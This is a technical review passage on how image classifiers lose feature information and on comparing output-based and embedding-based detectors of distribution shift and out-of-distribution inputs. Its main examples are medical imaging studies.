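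In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, and trained networks to classify either shape, colour or texture. Before training, all three features could be decoded from the networks above chance, colour most easily and texture least easily. Training made the target feature easier to decode and the others harder. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the non-target features were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode with each layer after it, though decoding stayed above chance.

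When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. They preferred colour to shape, and shape to texture. In some layers the less favoured feature ended up harder to decode than in an untrained network, even though it predicted every label. Unless a feature agreed with the label very often, the networks usually suppressed it about as much as an irrelevant one.

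Hermann and Lampinen found a more severe loss in a task whose inputs were strings of 32 binary digits rather than images. An easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, agreed with the label 80 percent of the time. A hard feature, which required combining digits nonlinearly, agreed with it 90 percent of the time. The networks relied on the easy feature. Decoders could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. Individual digits could still be decoded with about 80 percent accuracy, so the networks had kept some information about the digits but not about the combination that made up the hard feature.

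*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that how strongly a network represents a feature also depends on when the network learned it and where it appears in the input. A detector may therefore need many more images to detect a shift in one feature than in another that is equally useful for the task.

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about the embedding. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training images. They trained networks on versions with different degrees of matching and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. They then tested the same networks on birds against plain grey.

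| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 percent | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 percent | 38.4 | 94 |

A network that had never seen a water bird on land misclassified most images in its worst group. With the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. It had learned both the bird and the background features, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

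Kirichenko and colleagues kept the hidden layers and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which background and bird were unrelated. This method, which they call deep feature reweighting, matched or beat the best existing methods on standard shortcut benchmarks. Retraining the last layer can't add information to the embedding, so the embedding must already have contained the features that the retrained layer used.

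The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, so they may already have learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one. The bottom half showed a seven or a nine in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent on all three datasets. Logistic regression on the embedding still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in only 99 or 95 percent of the training images, logistic regression recovered the bottom half with nearly the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

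The embedding usually keeps a core feature if the shortcut sometimes fails in training or isn't much simpler than the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues note a similar finding by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who in 2022 got strong results by training only the last layer on data from a new setting. Hermann and Lampinen's binary-string task is an exception, since the easy feature was wrong a fifth of the time and the hard one still disappeared. That task is probably an extreme case, because it had only 256 training examples and a feature with no linear relation to the label. It is less clear whether the embedding would keep a faint opacity in an X-ray that also shows a bright metal token.

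The Waterbirds results also suggest that output-based detectors can sometimes detect a change in an underused feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an image's logits were close to the sum of the logits for its bird and its background. Suppose the bird adds or subtracts 1 from the difference between the two logits and the background adds or subtracts 3. The background then determines every predicted class, but the softmax probability of that class is 98 percent when bird and background agree and 88 percent when they don't. If matching backgrounds became less common, the mix of predicted classes might stay the same while these probabilities fell on average. In the networks of Shah and colleagues, however, the complex feature had no visible effect even on the logits.

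### What the last layer removes

The last layer turns an embedding z into logits by multiplying it by a weight matrix W and, usually, adding a constant to each logit. Leaving out the constants, take an embedding of three numbers and a classifier with two classes:

W = [1 0 1; 0 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The logits are z₁ + z₃ for pneumonia and z₂ + z₃ for no pneumonia. The embedding (2, 1, 0) gives the logits (2, 1). So does the embedding (5, 4, −3), which lies three steps away in the direction (1, 1, −1). Any movement in that direction cancels out in both sums. The directions with this property form the null space of W, and a change confined to them reaches neither the logits nor anything computed from them.

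Softmax removes another direction because it discards any constant added to all the logits. The embedding (2, 1, 5) has logits (7, 6), which give pneumonia the same probability as the logits (2, 1), 0.73, although the energy score falls from −2.3 to −7.3. The logits therefore preserve two of the embedding's three directions, and the softmax probabilities preserve one.

If the network represented lung opacity along (1, 1, −1), a test on the outputs would have no power against a change in opacity, but MMD on the embeddings could detect it. A feature can therefore be in the embedding without affecting the output. Retraining the last layer changes W, so this direction is no longer in the null space of W.

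The final layer tends to discard less information from the embedding as the number of classes grows. For ImageNet, the common vision transformer ViT-B/16 computes 1,000 logits from an embedding of only 768 numbers. If the columns of the final layer's weight matrix are linearly independent, the logits determine the embedding exactly, and a test on all the logits could in principle find any change that a test on the embedding could. Testing the embedding instead of the logits could help much more with pneumonia classifiers and other medical models that have few classes.

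### Scores that use what the logits miss

Several OOD scores for single inputs combine the network's output with a part of the embedding that has little or no effect on that output. Their results give some idea of how useful that part is for detection. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) discusses an older score, NuSA, which divides the length of the part of z outside the null space by the length of z. A low value marks the input as suspect. In the example with three numbers, NuSA is 0.63 for the embedding (2, 1, 0) and 0.20 for (5, 4, −3), although the logits are identical.

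Wang and colleagues compared scores by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspect than a random familiar one, where 50 percent is chance. On texture photographs, NuSA reached 95.5 percent and beat the scores based on logits or softmax probabilities. On iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, scores that ignored the classes did worse. Wang and colleagues explain that telling these images apart requires fine distinctions between classes, which the logits contain.

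Their own score, virtual-logit matching (ViM), uses both kinds of information. It finds the directions in which the training embeddings vary most and takes the residual r, the part of z outside them. An equivalent form of the score is

ViM(x) = α‖r‖ − log Σ exp ℓ_c

where ‖r‖ is the length of the residual, the sum runs over the logits ℓ_c, and α is a constant that puts the residual on the scale of the largest logit. The second term is the energy score. On four sets of unfamiliar images, with a network trained on ImageNet, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.91 percent, against 86.62 for the best earlier method.

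*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the residual as information lost in the projection to the logits. This is strictly true only of the part of the residual in the null space of W, the projection's weight matrix. ViM's residual is the component of an embedding along the directions in which the training embeddings vary least, and the logits may still depend on some of those directions.

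In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) consider small weights as well as zero ones. A class's logit is the sum of each embedding value times its weight for that class. If a weight is close to zero, even an unusual value in that position hardly changes the logit. They call this the attenuation hypothesis. Their score compares both the embedding and the list of products with their averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled logit.

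For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for images of that class and 8.14 for unfamiliar images that the network confidently assigned to it. The COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the products and the embedding separately on NINCO, a set of photographs chosen to contain no ImageNet classes. They measured how well each version classified familiar images while rejecting unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a ResNet-50, the products alone scored 0.365, the embedding alone 0.681 and the full method 0.699. With the newer network Hiera-H, the scores were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812. Adding the unweighted embedding to the products therefore made a large difference with ResNet-50 and almost none with Hiera-H. The ResNet-50 difference may partly reflect worse classification, since the reduced versions also chose the class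 by similarity.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits the embedding z into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it. The residuals of familiar images in a class tend to point in a common direction, which the method can estimate from about 13 training images per class. CORE computes the cosine of the angle between an image's residual and the common direction for its predicted class, standardizes this cosine and the energy score, and adds the two.

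Across five combinations of network and dataset, energy alone averaged an AUROC of 80.6 percent, the residual alone 81.3, and the two together 84.9, the highest of 17 methods. The residual did better than energy on all three ImageNet networks but worse on both networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Unfamiliar images very similar to the training classes remained difficult to detect because their residuals point in much the same directions.

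The residual is at right angles to the weights of only one class, so it can affect the logits of other classes. In the three-number example, adding 1 to z₂ leaves the pneumonia logit unchanged but raises the other logit by 1, which changes the softmax output. Yang and colleagues' claim that the residual signal is invisible to methods based on logits is therefore too strong.

The comparison with ViM also suggests that the null space isn't the main reason for these gains. Replacing the energy score with ViM raised AUROC by only 0.4 points on ResNet-50, where at least 1,048 of the 2,048 feature directions never reach the logits. The gain was 5.6 points on the transformer Swin-B, where as few as 24 of the 1,024 directions must be lost. Much of what the energy score misses on Swin-B is probably still in the logits and is lost when the score reduces 1,000 logits to one number. A batch detector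 that tests the whole logit or softmax vector might recover some of it.

Using the whole embedding does not guarantee a better result either. On ViT-B/16, with 1 percent of the training data for calibration, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 44.8 percent, worse than chance, while energy had 79.3. With all the training data, the nearest-neighbour score rose to 77.8. The embedding contained the information in both cases, but the score needed more data to use it.

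### What the embedding itself has lost

Some features never reach the embedding, or reach it too weakly to matter. A hidden layer can map different inputs to the same values, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* how much two images with the same output can differ. They built a network whose layers are all reversible, so the image can be recovered from its final vector. The classifier uses the first numbers in that vector as logits and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 percent, comparable to an ordinary ResNet-18's.

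Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the first image's logits for all 1,000 classes. They could combine almost any image content with any output this way. For an ordinary ResNet-152, they used gradient descent to find similar images whose logits matched approximately.

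They trace this excessive invariance to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The information that an image x gives about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Here z_s stands for the logits and z_n for the ignored numbers. The first term is the information the logits contain about the label, and the second is the information the ignored numbers would add. Training increases only the first term. If a metal token predicts every label in the training data, the first term can reach its maximum without any information from the lungs, and the second term is then zero. The second term may become large in a hospital without the tokens, and nothing in the training loss prevents this.

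In the reversible network, all the loss happens at the final step, so a test on the complete final vector would in principle miss nothing. Ordinary networks also lose information in earlier layers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examined this layer by layer in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same values in a chosen layer as a natural image did, and they call the result a model metamer. Since each layer depends only on the one before, the metamer also matches the original in all later layers.

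Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People's accuracy fell as the matched layer moved deeper, and was close to chance for the last layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise to people, yet the networks confidently assigned them the original class. The same was true of networks trained without labels. One network's metamers were often unrecognisable to other networks as well, which suggests that many invariances are specific to one model. These results fit the earlier point that an independent encoder also has blind spots, but usually different ones from the monitored model's.

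Both experiments show that very different inputs can share a representation, but the researchers built the inputs to do so, and a hospital will not receive X-rays like these. Decoding experiments give better evidence than metamers about how often a natural change falls into the blind spot.

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the embeddings of familiar ones. A related phenomenon, neural collapse, concerns the training images. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) summarises it as four tendencies that appear when training continues after the network has classified every training image correctly. Let h be the embedding of an image in class c, μ_c the mean embedding of the class, μ_G the mean over all classes, and w_c the weight vector of class c.

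1. Differences within a class vanish, so that h → μ_c.
2. The class means move to equal distances from μ_G and to equal, maximally wide angles from each other.
3. Each weight vector w_c comes to point in the same direction as μ_c − μ_G.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

The first and third tendencies together imply that h − μ_G approaches a multiple of w_c. In a fully collapsed pneumonia classifier, every training X-ray would have one of two embeddings. If the same were true of new X-rays, the embedding would carry no more information than the predicted class, and MMD on it could detect only changes in how often each class is predicted.

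Collapse is rarely complete in networks that people use, and new images may not collapse as the training images do. Liu and Qin found a trend towards collapse well before the end of training in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. After 50 passes through the data, embeddings of familiar images were already closer to the weight vectors than embeddings of house numbers were. A score that combined this closeness with the length of the embedding reached an AUROC of 94.4 percent, against 91.3 percent for softmax confidence. In this case, the trend made unfamiliar images easier to detect because their embeddings didn't follow it.

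Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that a structured residual also remains. The average cosine between an image's residual and its class direction was higher for familiar than for unfamiliar images in all five of their settings. The difference was about 0.05 to 0.09 for convolutional networks, 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and 0.33 for Swin-B, so the two transformers kept considerably more of this information.

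### Testing an earlier layer

If later layers have lost a feature, a detector can use an earlier layer. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a one-class classifier on the output of a single layer. Such a classifier learns the region that familiar inputs occupy. For convolutional layers, they averaged each channel over the image to keep the vectors short. They tried every layer and kept the one with the lowest detection error on a set of unfamiliar images, and it was always one of the earlier layers.

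The results below are for a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They give FPR@95, the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance, late layer | One-class classifier, early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 36.2 | 68.4 | 7.9 |
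| LSUN (scenes) | 27.8 | 63.5 | 2.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 21.2 | 16.9 | 4.4 |

The early layer did much better on all three sets, but some of the improvement may come from the different scores the methods use. Abdelzad and colleagues used TinyImageNet, which also appears in the results, to help choose the layer, although they report that three other sets led to the same choice. They also shrank the object and scene photographs from larger ones, and resizing can leave fine traces that an early layer would pick up easily. A detector that relied on these traces would be less useful for detecting a change in what the images show.

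The best layer also depends on the task. With the same architecture, it was the thirteenth residual layer for CIFAR-10 and the ninth for CIFAR-100. A hospital would have to choose its layer without an example of next year's shift, and a low layer may respond to every change in exposure. It could instead test an early layer, the embedding and the softmax output side by side. With the Bonferroni correction, each test would use a significance level of about 0.017 instead of 0.05. For a shift that appears in only one of the three, the hospital would need about a third more images to match the power of testing that layer alone.

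## What have side-by-side tests of batch detectors found?

Rabanser and colleagues guessed that shifts that leave a representation's distribution unchanged would be extremely unlikely unless an adversary designed them. If this holds for real data, a detector that uses only a classifier's outputs should seldom do much worse than one that uses more information about the image.

### Handwritten digits and small photographs

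Experiments by Rabanser and colleagues seemed to support their guess. They trained one classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10. They then altered the test data by removing images of one class, adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, or applying adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to make a classifier fail. Some experiments combined two of these changes, and the changes affected between 10 and 100 percent of the images.

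The table gives the share of all these shifts that each detector reported at a significance level of 0.05. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most. The untrained autoencoder is an encoder with random weights.

| What the detector tests | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs (BBSDs) | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
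| PCA | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Predicted classes (BBSDh) | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The softmax outputs did best at all three batch sizes, and the later medical studies took their output test from this work. But their lead depended on the statistical test. The figures for softmax outputs, pixels, PCA and the autoencoder come from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each number separately. With MMD instead, the detection rate of the softmax outputs on batches of 1,000 images fell from 0.70 to 0.50, the lowest of six representations, and the untrained autoencoder had the highest rate, 0.61.

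The detection rates behind these averages also varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, the test on softmax outputs always detected strong noise, but it detected the faintest noise only 10 percent of the time. When one class became rarer and nothing else changed, it detected the shift 70 percent of the time.

These experiments barely test the guess, because each simulated shift either changed how common the classes were or altered the images in a way not found in the training data. None changed the distribution, within every class, of a feature that already varied in the training images, such as the thickness of the pen strokes. A classifier can learn to ignore such a feature, and an output test is weakest at detecting shifts in features the classifier ignores.

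*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), which monitors a model that reads hospital records, has a similar limitation. It compared random projections, two forms of PCA and the model's own outputs on two synthetic shifts (added noise and swapped features). Its monitoring pipeline uses the model's softmax outputs with MMD.

### A classifier that ignores size and position

Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, tested the missing kind of shift. They used dSprites, a set of images of a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shapes come in six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. They trained a network to name the shape, and it classified every held-out image correctly. They then made certain sizes or positions more or less common and ran each detector 100 times, on batches of 10 to 10,000 images.

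The test on predicted classes could not detect these changes at any batch size. With a perfect classifier, the predicted class is the shape. Every shape comes in every size, so a batch with fewer small shapes still contains about as many hearts and squares as before. The test on softmax outputs detected the changes only in some cases, with large batches, possibly because the network was slightly less confident about some sizes than others.

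PCA and random projections showed the reverse pattern, doing better than the outputs when the positions changed but failing when one of the shapes became rarer. Wijaya and colleagues explain that a classifier trained end to end on one task is likely to keep only the information it needs for that task. PCA and random projections aren't trained for any task, so they keep some information about everything, but less about the shape than the classifier does.

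Rabanser and colleagues had also moved images around, and their output test often detected the change. The results probably differ because their classifier had not been trained on images displaced in that way, whereas the shape classifier had been trained on every position and learned to ignore it. Wijaya and colleagues likewise report that output tests detected noise and image distortion well. Varied training data therefore makes a classifier more robust to a feature, but makes its outputs less useful for detecting a change in how common that feature is.

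Their remedy is a concept-bottleneck detector. It uses a network that first predicts several properties people can name, called concepts. For dSprites these are shape, size, rotation and the two coordinates. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the concepts. The detector tests each concept for a shift and reports a shift if any of them has changed. It also ranks the concepts by a score:

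score of concept i = tᵢ / (t₁ + … + t_k)

where tᵢ is the test statistic for concept i and k is the number of concepts. Suppose the statistics are 0.30 for size, 0.06 for shape and 0.02 for each coordinate, leaving out rotation. Size then scores 0.75, which gives the engineers an idea of where to look. An ordinary output test gives no such hint.

This detector found changes in size and position as well as in shape, and overall it did as well as or better than the output tests and PCA. Its main drawback is that someone has to label every concept in the training images. It also misses changes in any property that nobody labelled, unless a labelled concept changes with it. On 3dshapes, a second set of images showing coloured objects in a room, the concept network had 91 percent accuracy on the original task, compared with 100 percent for the ordinary classifier. The network can also predict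 concepts poorly. On dSprites, it predicted size perfectly but got rotation right only 52 percent of the time, perhaps partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

Tests on predicted classes did much better than tests on softmax outputs for the 3dshapes classifier, which distinguished 32 combinations of size and shape. The softmax vector contains at least as much information as the predicted class, so the tests must have used it badly. Wijaya and colleagues attribute this to subtle differences between the classes, which left the probabilities near the decision boundary. The Bonferroni correction probably contributed, since it lowered the p-value threshold for each of the 32 tests to 0.0016.

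### Scanners and patients in medical images

Results on simple shapes might not hold for real images. Roschewitz and colleagues ran a similar comparison on medical images, with shifts that hospitals could plausibly encounter. They used two sets of chest X-rays, each with a pneumonia classifier; a set of mammograms called EMBED, with a classifier for four grades of breast density; and retinal photographs from three collections, with a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They varied the share of women, the mix of scanners or the mix of collections, and in separate experiments they varied how common each class was. For every setting, they drew 200 pairs of samples and counted how often each detector raised an alarm.

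One detector ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the monitored model's softmax outputs. The others ran MMD on embeddings, which Roschewitz and colleagues first reduced to 32 principal components. They compared five encoders, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture:

- a network with random weights;
- a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs;
- the monitored model itself;
- a network trained on ImageNet without labels;
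- a network trained without labels on medical images of the monitored kind.

The last two are self-supervised encoders. Their training method, SimCLR, makes a network produce similar embeddings for two altered copies of one image and different embeddings for different images.

On the chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5 percent of the changes in the share of women. This was about the same as its false alarm rate, so the test had no measurable power. The self-supervised encoders detected these changes 85 percent of the time on average with 250 new X-rays and every time with 1,000.

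On EMBED, with 250 new examinations of four mammograms each, the output test detected 25 percent of the changes in the mix of scanners, while every embedding test except the one with random weights detected at least 80 percent. Some of the output test's detections were probably due to chance, because it raised slightly more false alarms on this dataset than it should have.

These results are strong evidence against Rabanser and colleagues' guess. Nobody designed the shifts to deceive a classifier. A detection rate of 5 percent doesn't prove that the output distribution stayed exactly the same, but any difference was too small to help a hospital with 1,000 X-rays detect the shift.

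On EMBED, the monitored model's own embedding was among those that reached 80 percent. This suggests that much of its information about the scanner either didn't reach the outputs or reached them too weakly for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to detect.

Changes in the share of women were harder to detect, even from the embedding. In one of the X-ray sets, a test on the monitored model's embedding missed a fall from 44 to 25 percent, even with large batches. The hidden layers may have discarded the relevant features, or the reduction to 32 components may have removed them.

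The encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs missed the same fall, so using an encoder that wasn't trained on the monitored task does not guarantee good detection. The self-supervised ImageNet encoder had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of photographs, but without labels, and it detected changes in the share of women far more reliably. This is good evidence that training with class labels removes such features, although the two training methods also differ in other ways. The self-supervised ImageNet encoder sometimes did even better than the one trained on medical images, so a hospital could use an existing encoder instead of training its own.

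When class frequencies changed, the ranking reversed. The output test did best, and the embedding tests detected less than half of these shifts on average. This fits the guarantee that Lipton and colleagues proved for label shift. Roschewitz and colleagues wrongly define this kind of shift as a change in P(Y) that preserves P(Y|X), which is the condition for covariate shift. Label shift preserves P(X|Y). The error doesn't affect their results, because they created the shifts by resampling images according to their labels, which preserves P(X|Y).

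### Testing outputs and embeddings together

Each kind of detector missed shifts that the other detected, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined them in a test called Duo. For a model with C classes, Duo runs C Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs and one MMD test on self-supervised embeddings. It reports a shift if any of the C + 1 p-values is below α/(C + 1). At α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.017 for a two-class pneumonia model and 0.01 for the four-class breast density model. With 1,000 new images, Duo detected nearly every type of shift more than 80 percent of the time.

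Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt had combined detectors in much the same way in 2021, on 21 tabular datasets. Their classifier was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and they simulated ten types of shift. The most accurate detector overall used their calibrated threshold and combined tests on the softmax outputs with tests on every input column. Testing the columns alone was only slightly less accurate. Raw inputs are easier to test in a table because it usually has far fewer columns than an image has pixels, and each column tends to mean something by itself.

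They also found, in theory and in experiments, that output tests lose power as the classifier gets worse, much as Lipton and colleagues had seen with handwritten digits. But a better classifier may not help with features unrelated to the classes. Wijaya and colleagues' shape classifier was perfect, yet its outputs contained almost no information about size.

Roschewitz and colleagues also used the two tests to identify the type of shift. After Duo raises an alarm, the method runs much the same check that Lipton and colleagues proposed for the label shift assumption, with a self-supervised encoder as the feature map. It resamples the reference set to match the estimated class frequencies and compares the embeddings again. If they no longer differ, the method attributes the alarm to label shift. If they still differ, it concludes that there is covariate shift and compares the outputs again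 too. If the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it, the method concludes that label shift is also present.

With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified label shifts 95 percent of the time on average and mixed shifts 85 percent of the time. With 500 images, it correctly identified changes of scanner or collection 89 percent of the time on average.

### Why MMD did badly in another study

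In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about MMD. They compared three detectors on 130,486 retinal photographs, using a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. The detectors were the same output test, a domain classifier trained on the photographs, and a test based on MMD. In most experiments the new batch came entirely from one subgroup, such as lower-quality photographs, patients with other eye diseases, women, or members of one ethnic group.

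The domain classifier did best overall. After training on 500 photographs from each side, it always detected the shifts to lower image quality and to patients with other eye diseases when given batches of 500. The output test did as well on other eye diseases but was weaker on most of the remaining shifts. MMD did particularly badly on image quality.

Koch and colleagues computed MMD with a deep kernel, a similarity measure that contains a neural network, rather than applying it to embeddings from an existing encoder. They trained the kernel on images from both sides of the comparison to make the measured discrepancy as large as possible. They also shrank the photographs from 512 by 512 pixels to 96 by 96 because the larger size needed too much memory.

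With 1,000 training images and a batch of 500, a domain classifier on equally small photographs detected the quality shift 98 percent of the time, while the deep kernel detected it only 42 percent of the time, so the smaller images were not the main problem. Koch and colleagues suspect that engineers have more experience training classifiers than kernels. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a fixed kernel on an encoder already trained on a large set of images. The poor result for MMD is therefore evidence against a kernel learned from a few hundred or thousand images, but it provides little evidence about independent encoders.

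The choice of shifts explains much of the remaining difference. A blurred photograph or a second eye disease can easily change the predicted grade of retinopathy, which gave the output test a change to detect. The patient's sex, which human experts cannot identify from these photographs, is less likely to change the grade. The output test failed when the new batch contained only women, much as it had on the chest X-rays.

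The domain classifier detected this shift 79 percent of the time, but only after training on 30,000 photographs. The photographs therefore contain information about the patient's sex that the output test could not use. A small hospital might need years to collect that many, so the classifier would be of little practical help there.

The output test and the deep kernel also missed a shift to Latin American patients, who made up about 70 percent of the original data. The domain classifier detected it almost every time after training on 2,000 photographs. All three detectors detected shifts to smaller ethnic groups more easily, presumably because these shifts changed the data more.

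### When outputs did nearly as well

Kore and colleagues obtained better results from outputs, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They ran MMD on their classifier's outputs for 14 findings, on vectors from an autoencoder, and on both together. To create shifts, they added X-rays from one group of patients, such as men, people over 65 or intensive-care patients. The outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination, which was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone.

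Several differences from the study by Roschewitz and colleagues could account for this. Most of these experiments used 4,000 X-rays on each side, enough to reveal a fainter change. A classifier that predicts fourteen findings must also keep more information about the patient than one that predicts only pneumonia. Adding older or sicker patients changes the class frequencies, because these patients have different diseases, and outputs register such changes well. Kore and colleagues could not avoid these side effects, so they recorded them. Finally, they compared outputs with an autoencoder, which may be a weaker alternative than a self-supervised encoder.

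A rough calculation supports the last point. Even with 4,000 X-rays, the combined detector raised an alarm only once added men made up 40 percent of the batch. If half of the original patients were men, the share of men would have risen from 50 to 70 percent. Roschewitz and colleagues detected changes of similar size every time using a self-supervised encoder and 1,000 X-rays. The hospitals and tests were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

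Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons that Kore and colleagues could not explain. Adding 5 percent of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30 percent. They warn that a detector could therefore protect some groups of patients better than others.

They also examined a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. The combined detector raised an alarm for the first wave and another when it ended, both with a delay. They don't report results for the outputs alone during this period, so we can't tell whether an output test would have been enough.

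### The monitored model's own embeddings

Testing the monitored model's embedding avoids the information loss in its last layer. In October 2026, Badea and colleagues measured the difference on two released chest X-ray classifiers. They altered the images in ten ways, including brightness, blur, rotation and a covered centre, each at three severities, then ran their MMD test on either 64 principal components of the embedding or five of the logits.

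The embedding test raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the logit test in 52 percent. For the mildest alterations, the rates were 90 and 45 percent. For stronger alterations, they rose to 100 and 55 percent, so severity alone doesn't explain the logit test's misses.

Badea and colleagues also changed the embeddings directly, moving them in a direction that the last layer ignores. This is the null space from the example with three numbers, but in real medical classifiers. All 18 of the model's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The embedding test detected all six of these changes, and the logit test detected none. Detecting such a change may help find a faulty scanner, but it isn't evidence that the predictions have changed.

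In a typical case, about 87 percent of the squared movement of the altered X-rays' embeddings was in directions that could not affect the five logits. A random movement would have put more than 99 percent there, because only five of the 1,024 independent directions can affect the logits. The alterations therefore affected the logits far more than random movements of the same size would have, but the logit test still missed about half of the alterations.

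The embedding test had blind spots too. When Badea and colleagues moved the embeddings in a direction outside the 64 components that the test used, it detected none of six changes. In two further networks, they moved the embeddings by the smallest amount that would add the same value to every logit. The logit test detected all four of the larger changes, while the embedding test detected none. The embedding contained the change in full, but the 64 components also contained a lot of unrelated variation. Engineers who switch from outputs to embeddings will therefore probably lose some sensitivity to changes in the predictions.

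Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024) propose DriftLens, a faster test for the monitored model's embeddings, in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*. DriftLens calculates the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings and of the new batch's embeddings, then measures the distance between two bell-shaped distributions with those means and covariances. It repeats the calculation for each predicted class, which helps engineers find the classes that have changed most. DriftLens did better than four other tests in 15 of 17 combinations of model and dataset, which covered text, images and speech. It also ran at least five times faster than the other tests.

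All five methods used the same embeddings, so the comparison can't show what the embeddings lack. In 13 of the 17 cases, the new data also contained a class, or part of a class, that the classifier had never seen, and such inputs are often easier to detect than a new mix of familiar ones. One of the other cases resembles the two-bit example. A classifier learned to recognise occupations from short biographies in which all the nurses were women and everyone else was a man, and in the new data all the nurses were men and everyone else was a woman. DriftLens also cannot detect changes in the embeddings that leave the mean and covariance the same, both overall and within each predicted class. MMD with a Gaussian kernel doesn't have this limitation.

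### Which studies measured accuracy

A missed shift is serious only if it makes the predictions worse, and not all of these studies tested for that. Rabanser and colleagues measured accuracy, and in one experiment it did not fall even though their tests detected the shift. The classifier in that experiment had learned to recognise objects photographed from one side and then received photographs from the other. Kore and colleagues tracked several performance measures, whose averages over all findings barely changed under most shifts, including COVID-19. Badea and colleagues measured the change in five performance measures for every altered set of X-rays.

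Koch and colleagues measured performance separately for each subgroup. The classifier found between 50 and 79 percent of serious retinopathy cases, depending on the ethnic group, so some shifts between groups could do real harm. The shift that the output test missed for Latin American patients would have done almost no harm, because the classifier's overall accuracy and the share of serious cases it found (66 percent) were the same for them as for all patients together.

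Wijaya et al. and Roschewitz et al. report the clearest failures of output tests, but neither reports how the shifts affected the classifier. On the simple shapes, the classifier made no errors on held-out images of every size and position, so a different mix of those images could hardly have lowered its accuracy. For the chest X-rays and mammograms, the output tests may have missed a fall in accuracy, or only changes that did not affect it.

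## How well do a classifier's features flag single unfamiliar inputs?

If one of the clinic's patients has a lung disease that was absent from the training data, the clinic would need an OOD score rather than a batch test to flag that one X-ray. Researchers usually test such scores by leaving some classes out of training and checking how well the score separates images of those classes from familiar ones. Most of the results below are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

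### The familiarity hypothesis

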